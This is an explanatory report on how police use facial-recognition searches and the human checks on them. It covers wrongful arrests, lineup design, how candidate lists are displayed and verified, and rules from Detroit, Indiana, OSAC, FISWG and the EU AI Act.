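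In April 2026, the ACLU published a list of 14 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States, including Williams and Woodruff. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, attribute at least seven of the arrests to lineups tainted by a face search. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* later described another case, in which a North Carolina resident spent three months in jail, bringing the count to at least 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a different count, at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.

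All these counts cover only cases that became public. They also can't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many lineups follow a face search.

### Would either lineup format protect a lookalike?

Nobody has compared grouped and one-at-a-time display using suspects from a face search. The Notre Dame students saw the photos in every lineup one at a time, and the researchers left grouped display for future work. The results show that one-at-a-time display doesn't remove the danger.

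In the classic lineup experiments, one-at-a-time display greatly reduced picks of an innocent suspect who closely resembled the culprit, which gives some reason to expect a benefit from it. Greater caution among witnesses could explain part of that reduction. The decision rules from Kaesler and colleagues can separate the effects of caution and format. In this calculation, fillers have an average familiarity of 0, the lookalike 1 and the culprit 2. The third row raises the criterion by 0.37, the average difference between the formats in the older studies.

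| Six-photo lineup | Picked the culprit, when present | Picked the lookalike, when the culprit was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Together, criterion 1.5 | 64% | 27% |
| One at a time with a stopping rule, criterion 1.5 | 59% | 26% |
| One at a time with a stopping rule, criterion 1.87 | 51% | 18% |

When witnesses are equally cautious, an innocent lookalike is almost equally likely to be identified whether the photos are shown together or one at a time. More cautious witnesses identify him less often, but they also miss more culprits. In recent studies, showing photos one at a time hasn't made witnesses more cautious.

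Closer-matching fillers might help more. If police took them from the same search, the suspect would no longer be the only person software had picked for resembling the culprit. But witnesses would probably pick fillers more often, even when the culprit was in the lineup. One of the fillers might also be the culprit, since the search was meant to find him.

### Rules that require other evidence first

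Police could also keep people out of lineups when a face search is the only reason to suspect them. In 2020, a panel of eyewitness researchers that included Kovera recommended that police have evidence linking a suspect to the specific crime before any lineup, whether or not they used facial recognition.

The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police who identify a suspect through facial recognition from holding a lineup unless they have "other evidence" to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though some accounts date it to 2026. If police break the rule, a defendant can use the breach to support a claim of misidentification. A separate provision of the Indiana Code lets police use an approved alternative procedure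 when following the lineup rules is impracticable.

Detroit accepted more detailed rules when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The court can enforce them for four years under the settlement, which is attached to a *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Several of the rules address specific failings in his case.

| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule |
|---|---|
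| Police had no other specific evidence linking him to the theft | A supervisor must ensure that reliable, independent evidence supports suspicion before a photo lineup |
| The contractor had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup |
| The contractor knew about the face search | Officers may not tell a witness about the search |
| A detective who knew the suspect's photograph was in the room | Nobody who knows which photograph shows the suspect may be present at a photo lineup |
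| Police sought a warrant after the face match and lineup | Officers need further independent evidence for an arrest or warrant request |

Detroit also requires officers to show lineup photographs one at a time and bars them from using images derived from facial recognition in photo lineups. That ban wouldn't necessarily have helped Woodruff, because her lineup used a different picture from the one the search returned. Detroit also instructs officers to avoid fillers who look too much like the suspect, including faces found through facial recognition. This helps avoid confusing the witness, but it prevents officers from using the search to find equally close fillers.

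The requirement for other evidence probably matters more than the choice of display. At the Notre Dame students' rates, a witness's pick would raise a 19% chance of guilt to 39%. If other evidence had already raised that chance to 50% before the lineup, the pick would raise it to 73%.

Florida's legislature has considered a similar requirement. According to the Florida Senate, *HB 875* would require an evidence-based reason to include someone in a lineup and would limit the use of facial recognition.

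The value of such rules depends on what police count as other evidence. In one case on the ACLU's April list, Maryland detectives relied on a face search and their own comparison of the photographs to seek the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail. A detective's opinion that two faces look alike repeats the comparison that made her a suspect, whereas checking where she was at the time could have cleared her.

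## What should a review screen show, and what do current rules require?

Researchers have published two conflicting recommendations for displaying a candidate list. Stewart and Kukucka advise showing candidates one at a time, after reminding the reviewer that the culprit may not be on the list. Naser and colleagues advise showing them in a grid.

Stewart and Kukucka took their advice from eyewitness research. The one-at-a-time display comes from the 2011 lineup meta-analysis, and the reminder from a 1997 analysis of the instructions witnesses receive. Their own experiment tested neither, and it never included the culprit among the candidates, so it couldn't have shown how many correct matches reviewers would miss under a more cautious procedure.

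The reminder is easy to give and probably worth including, but it may not have much effect on its own. Participants in Rome had to find the target "if present", but still often picked somebody when the target was absent.

Naser and colleagues based their advice on that experiment, in which untrained people worked partly from memory. Its evidence is strongest for the choice Italian police have, between a grid and a column of four faces, because the grid reduced false alarms by a statistically significant amount only when compared with the column.

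The recommendations conflict less when we consider whether reviewers see the scores. Stewart and Kukucka's most cautious proposal also hides the scores and shuffles the candidates, but nobody has tested all these measures together. The closest group in Rome, which saw one face at a time without scores but in ranked order, had somewhat fewer false alarms than the group that saw the grid without scores. This gives agencies that hide scores a weak reason to prefer one-at-a-time display, while those that show scores have a slightly better reason to prefer a grid. Neither reason is strong enough to justify replacing a working system.

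### A grid first, then one pair at a time

A system can use both displays. The reviewer could pick out plausible faces from a grid, then compare each with the probe and record a decision on that pair.

Requiring a formal decision on every face in a long list would be risky, because even a low error rate per face adds up. Shortlisting the five most plausible candidates out of fifty reduces the number of decisions, but those five are also the faces the same reviewer is most likely to wrongly accept on a second look. The second look helps only if it reveals something the first one missed, such as a scar or the shape of an ear. Even if the reviewer wrongly accepted only 10% of shortlisted faces, five independent decisions would produce a false alarm on 41% of target-absent lists.

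Nobody has tested this design on a candidate list. Participants in Rome could open side-by-side comparisons from the grid, but only their final choice counted. Balsdon and colleagues simulated a passport workflow that used the reverse order, with single pairs first. Stewart and Kukucka's participants rated each candidate beside the probe before choosing, and most still picked an innocent person. That study had no group that skipped the ratings, so we can't tell whether rating each pair helped.

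Recording the decisions would be useful even if it didn't improve accuracy. The colleague who checked the Robert Williams match saw only the first examiner's report. A record of every candidate the examiner had opened and rejected would have given him more to check.

OSAC, the US body that drafts forensic science standards, may soon issue similar guidance for fingerprint examiners. Its *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026), a draft from August, recommends recording each candidate's score and rank, the decision on each candidate, and which candidates each examiner viewed. The draft covers only fingerprints and palm prints, but a face-search system could keep the same records.

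### When to reveal the scores

Stewart and Kukucka's proposal to reveal scores only after a first decision draws on a general method called Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded. Under this method, people avoid irrelevant information, and they document relevant information that could bias them and wait to look at it. For example, a candidate's criminal record would stay hidden, while a similarity score could appear later.

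Nobody has tested delayed scores on a ranked list with no match in it. The closest test is the passport-style experiment by Mueller and colleagues, which used single pairs and software that was always right.

Delaying the scores is also harder with a list than with a pair, because the order of the faces reveals much of the same information. Shuffling all fifty would hide the ranking but could push the right person to the last screen. A system could instead shuffle the faces within each screen of eight, though this is also untested. The most likely candidates would still come first, and the reviewer wouldn't know which of the eight scored highest.

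OSAC's fingerprint draft lets each agency decide whether to display rank and score. It recommends that agencies have a policy that weighs the gain in accuracy against the risk of bias, and it suggests delaying the information or hiding it from a second examiner.

The draft also recommends that auditors focus on decisions that disagree with the scores, such as a "hit" with a low score or a "no hit" with a high one. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but examiners who know about it may learn that they can avoid audits by agreeing with the software.

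### Shorter lists and a way to say no

Experiments support shorter lists more strongly than they support either layout, since even experienced examiners did worse with 100 faces. But a short list can leave out the right person when the probe image is poor.

An agency could show the top ten of fifty candidates and open the rest only after the reviewer had rejected all ten. The reviewer would then never see the other forty if the right person ranked near the top. But the reviewer would still go through all fifty if the right person wasn't in the gallery, so this wouldn't protect innocent people in the searches where they need it most. A score threshold could protect them by returning an empty list, but it would also exclude some true matches.

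OSAC's fingerprint draft recommends choosing the length of the candidate list by balancing the search success rate against the agency's resources. The draft should also include wrong identifications in that balance, since a longer list can increase them even at a well-staffed agency. It does warn that larger databases contain more prints that look like matches but are not.

Reviewers also need an easy way to reject the whole list. Stewart and Kukucka gave participants a "none of them" option, which was always the correct answer, but most picked somebody anyway. No experiment on candidate lists appears to have compared screens with and without this option.

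Rejecting a candidate means the reviewer sees a different person, while "inconclusive" means the reviewer can't tell from the images. Without an "inconclusive" option, a reviewer has to treat a useless probe as evidence for or against somebody. But people may not use the option when they should, since Merino and colleagues' participants stayed fairly certain even when the images were too poor for them to judge reliably.

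A minimum quality standard for probe images doesn't depend on reviewers noticing their own uncertainty. Detroit's 2023 policy bars officers from searching with low-quality images, according to Fitzgerald. A rule like that might have stopped the search that led to Williams before anyone saw a candidate list.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification, in which a qualified colleague makes a separate judgement without knowing the first reviewer's decision. They cite a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton to show that extra information can sway an examiner. Fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

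A verifier who receives only the probe and one candidate isn't really blind. The verifier could instead review the whole list from the beginning, or see the chosen face among fillers, as Yuen suggests.

IDEMIA Public Security (2025), which sells face-search software, reproduces a stricter workflow from the World Economic Forum. In it, two more experts review the result blind, and the agency reports a candidate only if all three agree.

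Requiring three reviewers to agree would eliminate most careless mistakes, but it could do much less to stop them from all choosing a convincing lookalike. In the 2010 mug-book study by Thompson and colleagues, 65 of 96 students selected the same innocent woman and 53 selected the thief. The table shows how often reviewers working independently would all select each woman at those rates.

| Reviewers who must agree | All select the thief | All select the innocent woman |
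|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | 68% |
| Two | 30% | 46% |
| Three | 17% | 31% |

Each extra reviewer reduces the risk to the innocent woman but reduces the chance of catching the thief by a larger proportion. At first she is 1.2 times as likely as the thief to be selected, and with the extra reviewers she is 1.8 times as likely. Those students worked from memory and could choose several people, so the percentages don't apply directly to police reviewers. Still, extra reviewers would have the same effect whenever an innocent candidate fooled reviewers more often than they recognised the right one. Blind verification prevents one reviewer's opinion from influencing another, but it can't make their errors independent when the face itself causes them.

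### What professional guidance covers

No rule appears to require either a grid or one-at-a-time display for face-search candidate lists. Existing guidance mostly covers who reviews the list, what they compare and how police may use the result.

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) is the main professional body in this field. It has more than 50 members, including police forces, intelligence organisations and software developers (Biometric Update, *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*, 2023). The group invited public comment on ten documents until May 8, 2026 (OSAC, 2026).

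Fitzgerald's slides describe one of these drafts, on using face comparison results as investigative leads. Under the draft, every lead must carry a disclaimer that it is not a positive identification, and police shouldn't arrest someone on the lead alone or rely only on an eyewitness to corroborate it. The slides also describe a procedure in which one person reviews the candidate list and a second verifies the result, but they include no rule on how to display the faces.

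Other standards apply after the reviewer has chosen somebody. The draft *New Guide for Facial Comparison* from ASTM, an international standards organisation, covers comparing faces by eye and explicitly excludes facial recognition algorithms, so it gives no advice on what to do with ranks and scores. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), the version of the guide on OSAC's registry distinguishes quick "assessment", more careful "review" and rigorous "examination". FISWG's glossary classes checking a candidate list as review.

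NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* page lists a standard, still in development, for training reviewers. None of the titles of the listed standards mentions displaying candidate lists.

The National Academies' 2024 report came closer to the question. It recommended a national working group to advise, among other things, on whether systems should give more information about confidence in each candidate or show only an unranked list of candidates scoring above a minimum. The report didn't choose between these options, and either could appear in a grid or one face at a time.

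### What police policies require

The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026), which applies to a unit of the state police, is a detailed example of current American practice. A trained analyst compares the most likely candidates with the probe. If a candidate looks promising, the analyst "should" send the probe and the examination results to a colleague for peer review. This isn't blind verification, because the colleague receives the first analyst's findings.

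Other parts of the procedure are better designed. The analyst checks a candidate's background against the facts of the case only after the peer reviewer agrees, which keeps that information out of the face comparison. If the analyst finds no likely candidate, the investigator doesn't receive the rejected faces and so can't pick one. The policy has no rule on layout, candidate order or whether to show scores.

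FISWG's guide to editing probe images could affect false alarms more than layout does. If a search finds no potential candidate, the guide recommends editing the image and searching again. It describes up to five rounds, from cropping the face to replacing missing features. Each round can bring up new lookalikes, and the process stops when one seems plausible. If a reviewer wrongly accepted somebody on 5% of lists that didn't include the target, five independent searches would raise the chance of a false alarm to 23%. Real searches would overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but a reviewer should still know how many searches failed before the current list.

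When an image has been edited, the guide requires reviewers to compare candidates with the original. This is the clearest existing rule about what belongs on the screen. NIST (2026) repeats it in a warning about generative AI tools, which can make a blurred face look sharper by inventing detail. If a system showed only the edited probe, reviewers might match a candidate to features the software had made up.

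US federal guidance is less specific. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security recommend that police manually review the top candidates before focusing on one. This discourages police from stopping at the first plausible face, but they could follow it with either a grouped or a one-at-a-time display.

British forces can adjust the list's length and the score threshold, but neither setting determines the layout. NPL (2025) describes the same two settings in software that officers use on mobile devices. Phones would complicate any rule on layout, because eight faces that are easy to compare on a desktop monitor could be too small on a phone.

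Written policies commonly require training. *Guiding Principles for Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, from a task force that the IACP (the US police chiefs' association) helped run, includes training for users. According to Biometric Update, a group of city police chiefs went further in 2021 and recommended that only trained specialists who aren't directly involved in the investigation have access to the technology.

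Practice has lagged behind. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 GAO audit which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. These figures are more than three years old and don't cover local police. Requiring a course may not solve the problem, since Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of face-comparison training as small and inconsistent.

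### The European Union's duties on human oversight

The EU's AI Act classifies software for identifying people from recorded images as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. A screen that showed "87%" without explaining the scale would be hard to reconcile with the first requirement. The article doesn't prescribe a layout or require scores to be hidden.

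The Act also requires two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The system's operator can be one of them. This verification need not be blind, so the second person might know what the first decided. EU or national law can exempt police from the two-person rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Even then, police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

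None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers biometric identification, and the later one covers AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.
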